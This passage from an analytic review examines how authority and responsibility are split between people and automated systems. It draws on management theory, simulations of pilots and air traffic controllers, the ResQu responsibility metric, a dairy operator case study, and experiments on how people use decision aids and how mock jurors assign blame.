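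If an employer used the table to decide whom to punish, a supervisor at level 6 would never have a reason to intervene. A supervisor who vetoes an action becomes responsible for what follows, while one who does nothing leaves responsibility with the computer. In the earlier calculation, the threshold for overriding was B / (A + B), where A is now the supervisor's penalty for letting a wrong action through and B is their penalty for stopping a correct one. Because a supervisor who does nothing isn't punished, A is zero and the threshold rises to 1.

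At level 5, suppose "shared" means that the supervisor bears half of the penalty for approving a wrong action, but all of it for refusing a correct one. The threshold is then 1 / (0.5 + 1), so the supervisor should refuse only when the machine is more than about 67% likely to be wrong. These penalties are only an illustration, and Bouzekri and colleagues do not propose using their table this way. But if a label determined who was punished, it could discourage people from overriding the machine, even if it is harmless when used to trace a fault.

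Their reading of driving automation raises a similar problem. At level 2 of the car industry's scale, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and intervenes as necessary. Bouzekri and colleagues say that once the driver has switched the system on, the driver is responsible for everything except steering and speed control. If the car drifts out of its lane, the system caused the movement, but the driver had a duty to watch for it. A court would still have to decide whether the driver should have intervened.

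### Four cases in which the definitions disagree

The table applies three definitions of authority to four invented cases. The middle column combines Feigh and Pritchett's "assigned" with IJtsma and colleagues' "required" because both give the same result in these cases.

| Case | Authority as resources (Johnson) | Authority as the task of executing (Feigh and Pritchett; IJtsma and colleagues) | Authority as permission (Bouzekri and colleagues) |
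| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission without means: a manager has the job of reviewing an AI system's hiring scores and may reject any of them, but cannot see what they are based on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Means without permission: a technician can see that a production line needs to stop and can reach the switch, but only the supervisor may stop it | Yes | No | No |
| Execution without understanding: a pilot must immediately fly a manoeuvre that an alert commands, with no time to check it | Yes for flying it, no for judging it | Yes | Yes |
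| Supervision with means: a pilot with good displays and plenty of time watches the autopilot hold an altitude | Yes | No | Yes |

If authority means permission, an employer in the first case could truthfully say that the manager had full authority to reject the scores. Under the resource definition, permission alone is not enough.

The resource definition can miss whether a person is permitted to use what they have. The technician has the knowledge and the switch, but could lose their job for using the switch. Arguably, nobody has "given" them the resource if using it is forbidden, but Johnson's wording doesn't settle this, so it is safer to check permission separately.

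The third case comes from Feigh and Pritchett, who note that procedures or regulations may require a person to act as an "unthinking servo-actuator", like a motor that moves a control to the commanded position, for a machine that only gives alerts or suggestions. That machine ranks low on the scale of automation levels because the person carries out the action, but in practice the machine's output determines what the person does. Feigh and Pritchett also mention pilots who report being "cognitively railroaded" into relying on a machine because working out a response themselves would be too difficult in the time available.

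Under the middle definition, the pilot in the last row has no authority over the altitude because the autopilot is doing the work. If the pilot is responsible for the altitude, there is a mismatch, even though they can correct the altitude at any time. This example is the clearest reason to keep the mismatch separate from the double-bind.

### Whether authority and responsibility should be equal

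Management writers discussed the relation between authority and responsibility long before anyone applied it to computers. In *General and Industrial Management*, the French industrialist Henri Fayol called responsibility the "natural consequence and essential counterpart" of authority. *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)* adds that he meant responsibility to include sanctions, either rewards or penalties. HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management* gives his definition of authority as "the right to give orders and the power to exact obedience", which combines permission with means.

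Fayol wrote that anyone with authority should have responsibility, but he did not write that anyone with responsibility should have authority. The passage therefore supports only half of the rule people often summarise it as, that authority and responsibility should be equal. Fayol was also worried about the opposite problem from Woods's. According to HRM Guide, he thought commercial managers deserved higher pay than senior civil servants because the civil servants exercised authority without responsibility.

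Fayol held that responsibility should be no smaller than authority. In the ordering that Flemisch and colleagues proposed, it should also be no larger. Together, these limits would make the two equal. Fayol's limit would rule out a software supplier deciding how a medical program ranks its recommendations and then disclaiming liability for them in the contract. The limit from Flemisch and colleagues would protect a doctor from having to answer for a ranking they had no means of checking.

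The British management writer Lyndall Urwick included the equality of authority and responsibility in his list of principles. The Business Professor's *Urwick's 10 Principles of Organization* lists this as "correspondence" between the two in each position, and also lists the principle that a superior's responsibility for the acts of subordinates is "absolute". These two principles are compatible if authority means the right to choose, instruct and dismiss people, because a superior has that right over everyone below them. They conflict if authority means having the resources to judge and stop each act, because no manager of a large organisation has those resources.

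Command responsibility is the doctrine that a military commander answers for the conduct of subordinates. In international criminal law, it generally applies to commanders who had effective control over their forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to do what they could to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore gives less support to Urwick's absolute version than it appears to, because these conditions tie responsibility more closely to what the commander could do. Commanders still can't escape blame by remaining ignorant of things they should have found out.

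### Holding managers accountable for more than they control

The Harvard management researcher Robert Simons directly challenges equality. He compares a manager's "span of control", the resources available to them, with their "span of accountability", the measures their employer uses to evaluate them. His idea of control is close to Johnson's idea of authority. Simons calls the difference between the two spans the entrepreneurial gap.

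Simons drew on more than 100 field studies of organisations ranging from soft-drink companies to the military. According to strategy+business' summary, *Broader Reach, More Innovation*, 70% of the organisations set managers targets that went beyond the resources they controlled. Simons concluded that companies did this deliberately, so that managers would find new strategies and work with other departments.

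For example, executives at an investment bank wanted more innovation. They had been evaluating group heads on transaction volume, and then made the group heads accountable for bringing in business, distributing resources and deciding when to cut costs. In contrast, executives at a technology start-up who wanted more efficiency gave managers narrower responsibilities and strict performance standards.

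The bank is an imperfect example of a gap, because someone who decides how to distribute resources has gained control as well as accountability, and the change may have increased both. The 70% figure shows that gaps are common among the organisations Simons examined. Whether gaps improve results is still unknown from this figure, since firms that stretch their managers may differ from other firms in many ways.

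Simons and Dávila (2021), in *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change*, followed one company, the German multinational Henkel, more closely, up to 2013. When Henkel announced a new strategy in 2008, its senior managers deliberately made people accountable for more than they controlled, to encourage individual initiative. The study is good evidence that a large company can use this gap on purpose, but it doesn't show how much the gap contributed, because it covers only one company, which changed its strategy at the same time.

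Simons also sets limits. *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (2005), a summary of one of his articles, describes two further spans: how widely a person must influence others, and how much support they can expect from outside their own unit. The four should balance:

control + support = accountability + influence.

These quantities have no common unit, so this is a guide for thinking about a job, not a calculation. It means a manager can answer for more than they control if colleagues will help make up the difference. For example, a product manager with no engineers can still deliver a new feature when the engineering department shares the goal. Elided Branches (2015), a blog that discusses Simons's work, argues that holding people accountable for more than they control requires the organisation to agree on its priorities. Without that agreement, the people best at office politics tend to win.

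Woods's user lacks the support that a manager can draw on. A manager has months to borrow staff, negotiate a budget or persuade a colleague, while an operator may have seconds and cannot persuade a program to share information that its designers left out. Companies also use the gap to get people to try new things, whereas the supervisor of an automated descent mostly needs to notice a known kind of problem and respond correctly. Simons found that organisations kept accountability and control closely aligned for work that exploits existing operations, although this covered only a small number of tasks and functions.

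The penalties also differ. A manager whose results depend partly on luck may have a bad quarter followed by a good one, so the evaluation becomes a better guide to their work over several years. An operator may be dismissed or prosecuted over a single event. If they couldn't have prevented it, they learn nothing from the penalty about how to do the job better, though they may learn to avoid the job.

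Simons's argument still has some merit for people who supervise machines. A pilot who knows they will have to answer for a descent has a reason to prepare carefully and to complain about a bad display. Flemisch and colleagues note that an organisation assigns responsibility in advance to motivate people and evaluates them afterwards. The responsibility and the evaluation need not have the same scope. An airline could ask a pilot to take responsibility for the whole flight and, after an incident, judge the pilot only on what they could have known and done. The pilot would still have to explain everything that happened, but would not be punished for a fault that no display revealed.

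The case for a gap is stronger higher up in the organisation. The executive who buys a diagnostic program does not control each diagnosis, but can hire more staff, choose a different program, pay for additional tests or give doctors more time per patient. Holding that executive accountable for the program's errors puts pressure on someone who can provide what the doctors need, whereas holding only the doctors accountable does not.

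## Models and simulations that measure the mismatch

Engineers can use simulations to estimate how much extra work a mismatch between authority and responsibility creates before anyone builds the system. Researchers have also tried to calculate how much a person's decisions change the outcome. The results of both methods depend heavily on what the modeller assumes people will do.

### Three aircraft and one controller

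IJtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One comes from the west and two come from the east, 60 seconds apart, and the two streams later merge. The simulation can also include a request from the western aircraft to land first, as a medical flight might, so that the other two have to fit in behind it. The four agents are three flight crews and an air traffic controller.

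The work consists of eight blocks. Four involve directly controlling the aircraft's vertical profile, lateral path, speed and configuration. Three involve managing the plan for the vertical profile, lateral profile and speed. The last is dealing with unusual situations.

IJtsma and colleagues divided authority over the eight blocks between air and ground in five ways. The crews perform none, three, four, five or all eight, and the controller performs the rest. Authority here only means being assigned the task. The researchers divided responsibility in the same five ways and paired each division of authority with each division of responsibility, which gives 25 allocations.

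Each division adds blocks to the crews' list without removing any, so the number of mismatched blocks is the difference between the number the crews perform and the number they are responsible for.

| Blocks the crews perform | Responsible for 0 | Responsible for 3 | Responsible for 4 | Responsible for 5 | Responsible for 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
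| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Five of the 25 allocations have no mismatch. The other 20 have between one and eight mismatched blocks. In half of them, the controller is responsible for something the crews do, and in the other half, the crews are responsible for something the controller does.

During a run, the software checks for mismatches and immediately gives the responsible agent a monitoring action whenever it finds one. It also records each time an agent needs information that another agent has set.

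In one allocation, the crews perform four blocks but are responsible for only three. The only mismatch is speed control, which the crews perform and the controller is responsible for. The controller's workload peaks between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and heavy monitoring begins at 100, 180 and 480 seconds. (The caption to this result gives the reverse allocation, but the controller would then have nothing to monitor.) A total for the whole run would hide these bursts, which could overload a controller who can cope with the average workload.

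Across all the allocations, giving the crews more tasks increased their work and reduced the controller's. The amount of monitoring depended on how authority and responsibility were combined. When IJtsma and colleagues added task work and monitoring together, the total demand on an agent depended more on its responsibility than on its authority.

Delegation may bring so little relief because a controller who remains responsible for the delegated actions has to check them. Suppose a block contains 100 actions. If the controller hands the block to the crews but remains responsible for it, the controller still has 100 tasks, which are now checks, and the crews have 100 actions of their own. To reduce the controller's load, someone else has to take over the responsibility as well.

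By this count, though, authority and responsibility should matter equally, because an agent has 100 things to do whether they perform the block, are responsible for it, or both. The greater influence of responsibility must come from some other feature of the simulation, which the paper doesn't explain. The finding that responsibility creates work is more reliable than the finding that it creates more work than authority does.

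The agents would still need to communicate if every mismatch were removed. The tasks themselves required the most information exchange when air and ground shared the work about equally, because their actions had to fit together, and the least when one side did everything. Monitoring required further exchanges, which depended on the mismatches.

The simulation cannot test whether a mismatch leads to monitoring, because the software adds monitoring wherever it finds a mismatch. The monitoring actions are placeholders that don't model anyone reading a display or judging what it means. A real controller might check one speed change in ten, or none. The results therefore estimate how much work it would take to check everything. They don't show whether anyone would do so, or what would happen if they didn't.

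IJtsma and colleagues modeled the agents as perfect so that any problem they found would come from the allocation and not from a slow or careless operator. The method is therefore useful for ruling out plans, since better training would not fix a plan that demands too much even of a controller who acts instantly and never makes a mistake.

### Counting mismatches in the cockpit

The earlier Georgia Tech report for NASA measures mismatch in two ways. The static measure is the number of mismatched functions, which Johnson counts using only a list of assignments. The dynamic measure uses simulated flights to count the monitoring actions the mismatches cause and time how long those actions take.

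Johnson applied both measures to the four cockpit allocations described earlier, which divide ten functions between pilot and automation. In the highly automated allocation, the pilot is responsible for three functions that the computer performs: following the vertical profile, managing the waypoints and communicating with the controller. The pilot takes over communication in the mostly automated allocation, communication and the vertical profile in the mixed one, and all three functions in the mostly manual one, so the count of mismatches falls from three to zero.

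The count of zero mismatches for the mostly manual allocation is odd, because the autopilot and autothrottle still control heading, vertical speed and airspeed. Johnson assumes that a system certified for these basic tasks may count as responsible for them. But no organisation or court can hold an autopilot accountable, and although certification gives the pilot good reason to trust an autopilot, the pilot in command still answers for the airspeed. If these three functions also count as mismatches, every total rises by three.

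| Allocation | Mismatches by Johnson's count | Mismatches if the pilot also answers for heading, vertical speed and airspeed | Average number of pilot actions per simulated flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly automated | 3 | 6 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 5 | 544 |
| Mixed | 1 | 4 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 3 | 773 |

The last column comes from simulations of a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. Johnson ran ten versions of the flight. One was normal, three had a late clearance to descend, three had an unexpected change of route and three had an unexpected tailwind. The simulated pilot worked in the strategic, tactical or opportunistic mode and could handle at most 3, 7 or 50 tasks at once. Running every combination with four allocations took 360 runs. The averages in the table come from the runs with the limit of 50, which never constrained the pilot.

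The allocations with the most mismatches needed the fewest pilot actions, so the number of mismatches is a poor measure of total workload. The mixed allocation needed the most actions, because the pilot had to set the vertical targets while also monitoring the computer's lateral path. The highly automated allocation did not differ significantly from the mostly manual one in the number of actions or the time they took. Automation mainly changed the kind of work, and most of what remained was monitoring. These significance tests compare simulation runs that Johnson designed, so they are weak evidence of how much real pilots would vary.

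Mismatches caused more monitoring in the two more automated allocations, but only while the pilot had attention to spare. The pilot dropped all of this extra monitoring in the opportunistic mode, and some of it on reaching the limit on simultaneous tasks, and so stopped checking the waypoints while still responsible for them.

Johnson built this behaviour into the model by defining the opportunistic mode to include only essential checks of altitude and speed, and generally giving monitoring a lower priority than other work. This is a plausible description of a busy person, but the simulation doesn't confirm it. IJtsma and colleagues assumed the opposite, that the responsible agent checks every time. A mismatch then requires extra effort, whereas under Johnson's assumption it can leave the automation unsupervised during a busy period.

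The late clearance comes closest to Woods's double-bind. The flight management computer has a programmed maximum rate of descent, usually lower than the aircraft can achieve. A pilot can change this limit on the keypad, but Johnson assumes the pilot doesn't notice it. The pilot therefore has permission and a working control but lacks the information to use them. In these runs, the two more automated allocations broke more air traffic restrictions than the two more manual ones. The more automated allocations did better when the pilot worked in the strategic mode, anticipated the late clearance and slowed down beforehand.

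With a tailwind, the result reversed. The more automated allocations broke fewer restrictions because the computer adjusted the flight path continuously, while the pilot updated the targets only at intervals. A designer who only minimised the number of mismatches would lose this advantage.

### How much a person's decisions change the outcome

Counting monitoring actions shows how busy the responsible person is, but not whether their decisions affect the outcome. Douer and Meyer try to measure that effect with their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model, which calculates causal responsibility as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the person alone.

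The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is. If a variable X can take several values, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The model's general formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the final action that the person and the machine carry out together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements of its surroundings, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the total uncertainty about the final action, and the numerator is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the machine's measurements, analysis and selected action. The person is the only other source of variation in the model, so Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person.

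If the machine makes a recommendation Y and the person makes the final choice X, the formula reduces to

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose a machine recommends acting in 50 of 100 cases and not acting in the other 50, and the person overrides five recommendations of each kind. The person then acts in 50 cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. Whatever the machine recommends, there is a 90% chance that the person follows it and a 10% chance that they don't, so

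H(X | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The person's causal responsibility is 0.47 / 1, or 47%, even though they overrode only 10% of the recommendations. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of overrides, always split evenly between the two recommendations.

| Overrides in 100 cases | Causal responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 10 | 47% |
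| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 0% |

The score measures how far a person's choices vary independently of the machine, and a high score doesn't mean that the choices are good. A person who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100%. The two habits that Woods predicted, accepting everything and rejecting everything, both score zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the choice.

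Douer and Meyer's main example is an imagined weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. One object in five is a target. The person and the machine examine different evidence, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. Each has its own sensitivity, which here means the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's causal responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as sensitive, the person's responsibility is close to zero. The person can still override every recommendation but rarely has a good reason to. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's responsibility is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor, because the person has less reason to defer to a poor machine.

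These figures assume that the person and the designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. If they disagree strongly, a person whose machine is three times as sensitive as they are may have a causal responsibility of 40–50%, compared with less than 10% when they agree. For example, someone who thinks hitting a civilian is much worse than the designers thought would reject many of the machine's recommendations. Their share of the outcome would then come from their values, since the machine is still much better at recognising targets.

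The score is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two arrangements may be smaller than people think, but their model leaves out time. If the operator has only two seconds to react, a weapon that fires by default may fire before they understand the situation, while one that waits for approval will not fire without them.

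### An operator who should always obey the alert

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel that stores milk in 30 containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. Occasionally an electrical short triggers the signal while the container still holds milk, and flushing it then ruins the milk. An operator who doubts a signal can climb a ladder and look inside the container, but this means leaving the control room for about 15 minutes.

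In a working month, the 30 sensors produce about 3,888 correct alerts and one false alert. The operators also have their own information because they connect the pipes when a container is refilled, and they estimated that they could tell whether a container was empty nine times out of ten. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary check costs 750.

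Suppose the operator sees an alert but thinks the container still has milk in it. False alerts are so rare that this doubt raises the chance that the alert is false from 0.03% to only 0.2%, so the container is still 99.8% likely to be empty. The expected cost of flushing it is about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. By the formula used earlier for Woods's double-bind, checking is worthwhile only if the alert is more than about 13% likely to be false.

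A rational operator therefore obeys every alert. The alert completely determines the operator's choice, so the conditional entropy H(X | Y) and the operator's causal responsibility are both zero.

The operator is still accountable. Douer and colleagues asked five employees to judge three imagined incidents. In the first, an operator obeys a false alert during a busy shift and the factory loses 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the imagined operator had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor considered the imagined operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.

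In another incident, the operator doubts an alert and goes to check, but the alert is correct and the delay costs 750 shekels. Most of the five respondents thought checking was right, yet three still held the operator responsible for the loss. An operator in this factory could apparently be blamed for accepting an alert or for questioning one, as in Woods's double-bind. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, however, because there were only five respondents, each in a different job.

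The calculation leaves out the shift supervisor's argument that, in the first incident, the operator could have called and asked the supervisor on duty, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. But the managers' criticism is easier to make after the milk has been ruined. If the operator has only an ordinary suspicion, a call that settles the matter saves about 11 shekels on average. A 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels, so the saving covers about 14 seconds of delay.

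A display showing when each container was last filled would be more useful than a call. Milk usually lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling would immediately look wrong. The operator would then sometimes have good reason to override an alert, and their causal responsibility would rise above zero. The measure is therefore zero because of what the factory gives the operator to work with, which doesn't prove that a person has nothing to contribute.

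### What the calculation assumes

The operator in the calculation minimises the factory's costs. Real operators aren't fined for ruining milk, but managers and colleagues think less of them for it, so they also have a reputation to protect. Checking every doubtful alert would make sense only for an operator who feared ruining the milk more than 440 times as much as making an unnecessary check. Real operators may also misjudge the sensor or prefer to look. Douer and Meyer had already compared the model with people's choices in a laboratory study.

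The calculation also depends on the probabilities put into it. The operators' 90% accuracy is their own estimate, but an error in it would hardly matter, because their memory would have to be right about 99.8% of the time to justify a check. The false-alert rate is a bigger problem, because the model assumes that the system behaves the same way over time. A sensor that failed yesterday and hasn't been repaired is much less reliable than average, so an operator who knows about the fault should not treat its next alert like any other.

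The score is an average over many events, so it can be hard to interpret when interventions are rare but important. For example, a supervisor might veto one action in 1,000. If the machine recommends two options equally often and the vetoes are spread evenly between them, the score is about 1%. If the machine always recommends the same option, the score is 100%, because all the variation comes from the vetoes. Neither figure accounts for whether a veto prevented a minor delay or a fatal accident.

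Douer and Meyer contrast their score with an earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which assigns an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1) for a known outcome. N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other agents' actions, that would make this agent's action decisive. If a committee votes 3–0, one other member would have to switch before a given member's vote decided the result, so each member's responsibility is 1/2. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for design work because it is retrospective and ignores probability. Courts and investigators usually want to know about a single event, so they might find it more useful for the same reasons.

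An operator can also score zero and still have caused the outcome. Pressing the button was a cause of the ruined milk under the NESS test, because the sensor fault alone would not have released the detergent. ResQu measures only whether the operator added anything that the alert had not already determined. Anyone who cites a zero score in an operator's defence would need to explain this narrower meaning.

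A low score also doesn't show that the person is in a double-bind. A doctor who cannot judge a program's advice could get a low score, and so could an expert who can judge it easily but finds that it is nearly always right. Only the expert has the resources to override the program, but the two people's choices may look identical in the data.

### When decisions arrive faster than people can check them

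ResQu does not account for time, which is central to *The Responsibility Vacuum*, a January 2026 preprint by Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar. They consider software teams in which AI agents write code, automated tests check it, and a person must approve each change before it goes into use.

The preprint defines authority as the formal right to make a decision, with or without understanding it. It defines capacity as the ability to work out, in the time available, what a decision does and how it might fail. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it.

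Romanchuk and Bondar compare the number of decisions that need approval per unit of time (G) with the number a person can properly verify in that time (H). When G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand every decision. They argue that when G exceeds H by some factor τ, the reviewer has too little time to understand each decision and keeps approving them by relying on signs such as a passed test.

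Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a change and works eight hours a day, so H is 48 changes a day. If the agents produce 40 changes, the reviewer can study them all. If they produce 480, the reviewer has one minute for each. The approval records would look the same whether the reviewer spent a minute on each change and understood none, or studied and understood 48 (10%) and signed the other 432 unread.

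This example supports the main point but not the stronger claim that verification collapses beyond the threshold. The second reviewer still verifies 48 changes, which could prevent much of the harm if they are the riskiest ones. The firm could also hire nine more reviewers. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that capacity can grow, at best in proportion to staff, but point out that a firm can add agents with far fewer constraints. Their conclusion applies to organisations that hold individuals responsible for each decision, make nobody responsible for whole batches, and put speed ahead of careful review.

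Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests, a common response to faulty software, can make the problem worse. Tests can show that the code builds and passes the existing checks, but not that those checks are sufficient or that the change does what the team intended. A reviewer with one minute will look at the test results because reading the code takes longer. Over time, the team may start to treat passing tests as the normal basis for approval. If something then goes wrong, the reviewer can point to the tests, which may rely on an agent's report that it finished the task.

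More tests could also help by rejecting faulty changes before they reach the reviewer. The preprint gives this little weight because, under its definitions, approving a change based on a test result never counts as verification, however reliable the test is. By that standard, the dairy operator who obeys every alert isn't verifying anything either, even though obeying is the best policy. But the factory knows how often its sensors give false alerts. To rely on tests in the same way, a software team would need to know how often a change that passes every test is still wrong.

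Romanchuk and Bondar measure none of this. They describe their examples as schematic and say their argument depends only on the existence of the threshold τ, not on its value. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since a fixed amount of time divided among more decisions leaves less for each. But to find out whether reviewers actually stop reading at some volume, and whether extra tests make them read less, a firm would have to record how long reviewers spend on each change, and how many approved changes later prove faulty, as the volume rises.

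## Experiments on operators' choices and on who gets blamed

Woods predicted that people who can only accept or reject a machine's answers may end up accepting them all or rejecting them all. Their choice depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they are wrong, so experiments on how people use decision aids and on whom observers blame are both relevant to his prediction.

### How people use an aid they can overrule

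In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians use an expert system to diagnose faults. It is easier to tell in a laboratory whether someone defers too much or too little to a machine, because the experimenter knows how accurate the person and the machine each are.

Douer and Meyer (2019) ran two such experiments to test their ResQu model in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the first, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. An aid also showed a red light for a suspected defect or a green light for an intact item. The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether the choice was correct.

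Four in ten items were defective. A correct choice earned one point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two. Students were paid for taking part, and a high score improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

Half the students saw rectangles that overlapped so much that they could classify only about 69% correctly on their own. The other half had an easier version and could classify about 87% correctly. Every student judged 100 items with a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong aid, which was right 87% of the time. The analysis used only the second 50 items with each aid.

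The table compares the causal responsibility the model calculates for a perfectly rational student with the responsibility Douer and Meyer measured from the students' choices.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Calculated | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were close except when a student with low ability had the strong aid. These students should have followed the aid almost every time, but they kept relying on their own judgment. As a result, student and aid together were worse at telling defective items from intact ones than the aid was alone. Woods had warned that this could happen in a joint system.

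In the second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two strong aids. One was the same as before. The other had a designer who cared far more about missing a defect, so it showed a red light for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones. The model predicts that people should rely much less on the second aid, and they did. Their measured causal responsibility with it was 85%, against a calculated 73%. With the first aid it was 43%, close to the 46% in the first experiment and again far above the calculated 12%.

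The students handled the overcautious aid's red lights sensibly, given that only about half of those lights were right. But they wrongly distrusted its green lights, which were 99% reliable, and rejected items that looked long to them despite a green light.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the task with another 30 students, all with low ability, and reported how often, on average, the students rejected items under each light. Those averages allow a rough estimate of what the students' overrides achieved.

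| Per 100 items | Weak aid | Strong aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors by the aid | 31 | 13 |
| Overrides by the student | 29 | 15 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 14 | 5 |
| Overrides that introduced an error | 15 | 10 |
| Score from always following the aid | 26 | 69 |
| Score with the student's overrides | 22 | 53 |

With the strong aid, two out of three overrides were mistakes. Students rejected 38% of the aid's false alarms and 15% of its correct alarms, so they could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to justify overriding it so often.

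On average, these students did neither of the things Woods predicted. A few may have always followed the aid or always ignored it, but the average shows that most did not.

This isn't a direct test of his argument. The students had their own evidence about every item, whereas Woods's doctor may have no independent diagnosis. The students also got feedback within seconds. Most importantly, nobody held them to account, and the worst that could happen was losing two points. A direct test would keep the machine's accuracy fixed, vary the penalties for a wrong override and a wrong acceptance, and measure whether people switch between accepting everything and rejecting everything. Neither of Douer and Meyer's studies does this. Changing the aid's alarm threshold changes what the designer seems to care about, but not the student's own penalties.

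Operators might also make the opposite error and accept too much. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI-based hiring, describes "diffusion of responsibility", in which people who share a task, even with a machine, feel less responsible for it and leave more of it to their partner. But Douer and Meyer's students felt less responsible with the strong aid and still interfered more than they should have, so feeling less responsible did not make them passive, at least in this simple task.

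With the strong aid, taking away the students' power to override would have raised their score from about 53 to 69 but reduced their causal responsibility to zero. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes the same dilemma for people who supervise risky systems, and studies it with participants who monitor an autonomous delivery drone. Restricting what supervisors can do may make the system safer, but supervisors are there partly so that a person is morally responsible for the decision, and they cannot take on that responsibility if they have no real choice.

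### Judging one's own part and someone else's

After finishing all 100 items with an aid, the students in the 2019 experiments rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. Those with low ability gave themselves 4.3 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one. Across the six combinations of student ability and aid, the average ratings correlated at 0.94 with the average measured responsibility. Six averages are not many, but the pattern was the same in both experiments. The students seem to have judged their contribution mainly by how good the aid looked, and less by keeping track of their own decisions.

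Douer and Meyer also conclude that students judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. That conclusion is weaker, because students were asked how much they themselves had relied on the aid, but whether another person "remains responsible for the classification process", which could refer to a duty as easily as a contribution. For the strong aid, students with low ability gave the other person 4.3 and themselves 2.5. They may have thought that someone who contributes little can still be responsible. Douer and Meyer put both scales into a common form, which shows that the ratings moved in the same direction but removes the difference in level.

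The 2020 experiment is better suited to the question because a second student sat behind each of the 30 inspectors, watched everything and answered the same questions about that inspector.

| | Weak aid | Strong aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured causal responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Inspector's rating of own contribution (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating of the inspector's contribution (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

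Observers noticed that the inspector contributed less with the strong aid, but they saw a smaller difference than the inspectors did. Douer and Meyer later asked both groups which aid the inspector had relied on more, using a scale where 4 meant no difference and higher scores meant more reliance on the strong aid. Inspectors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0.

Inspectors were biased too, rating the weak aid lower than themselves although it was exactly as accurate as they were. Observers who saw the weak aid first rated it slightly above the inspector. So when the inspector and the aid both performed badly, inspectors tended to fault the aid, while these observers tended to fault the inspector.

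Douer and Meyer infer that managers may hold operators responsible for losses when the operators were right to trust the machine. The interviews at the Israeli dairy also support this inference, but this experiment supports it only modestly. On a seven-point scale, observers rated the inspector's contribution 0.6 points higher than the inspectors did when the aid was strong, and slightly lower when it was weak. The observers were also engineering students with nothing at stake, and they judged a long series of small decisions, whereas a manager usually looks back at one expensive mistake.

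### Doctors who disagree with AI

Researchers have studied how mock jurors assign blame after a single serious mistake. These jurors are members of the public who read about an imagined malpractice case and say how they would decide it.

Legal scholars had argued that doctors take a risk if they follow an AI system's advice to depart from standard care, the treatment a doctor would ordinarily give. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. According to HealthExec, each participant read one of four scenarios, in which the AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

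| AI recommends | Doctor | Was the care standard? | Did the doctor follow the AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard care | Accepts | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Rejects | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Accepts | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Rejects | Yes | No |

Participants' judgements depended on both whether the doctor gave standard care and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues called this the "follow both" model, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. A doctor who accepts advice to give standard care does well on both counts. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice also gives standard care, which the legal scholars expected to be safe, but rejecting the AI counts against them and they get no special protection.

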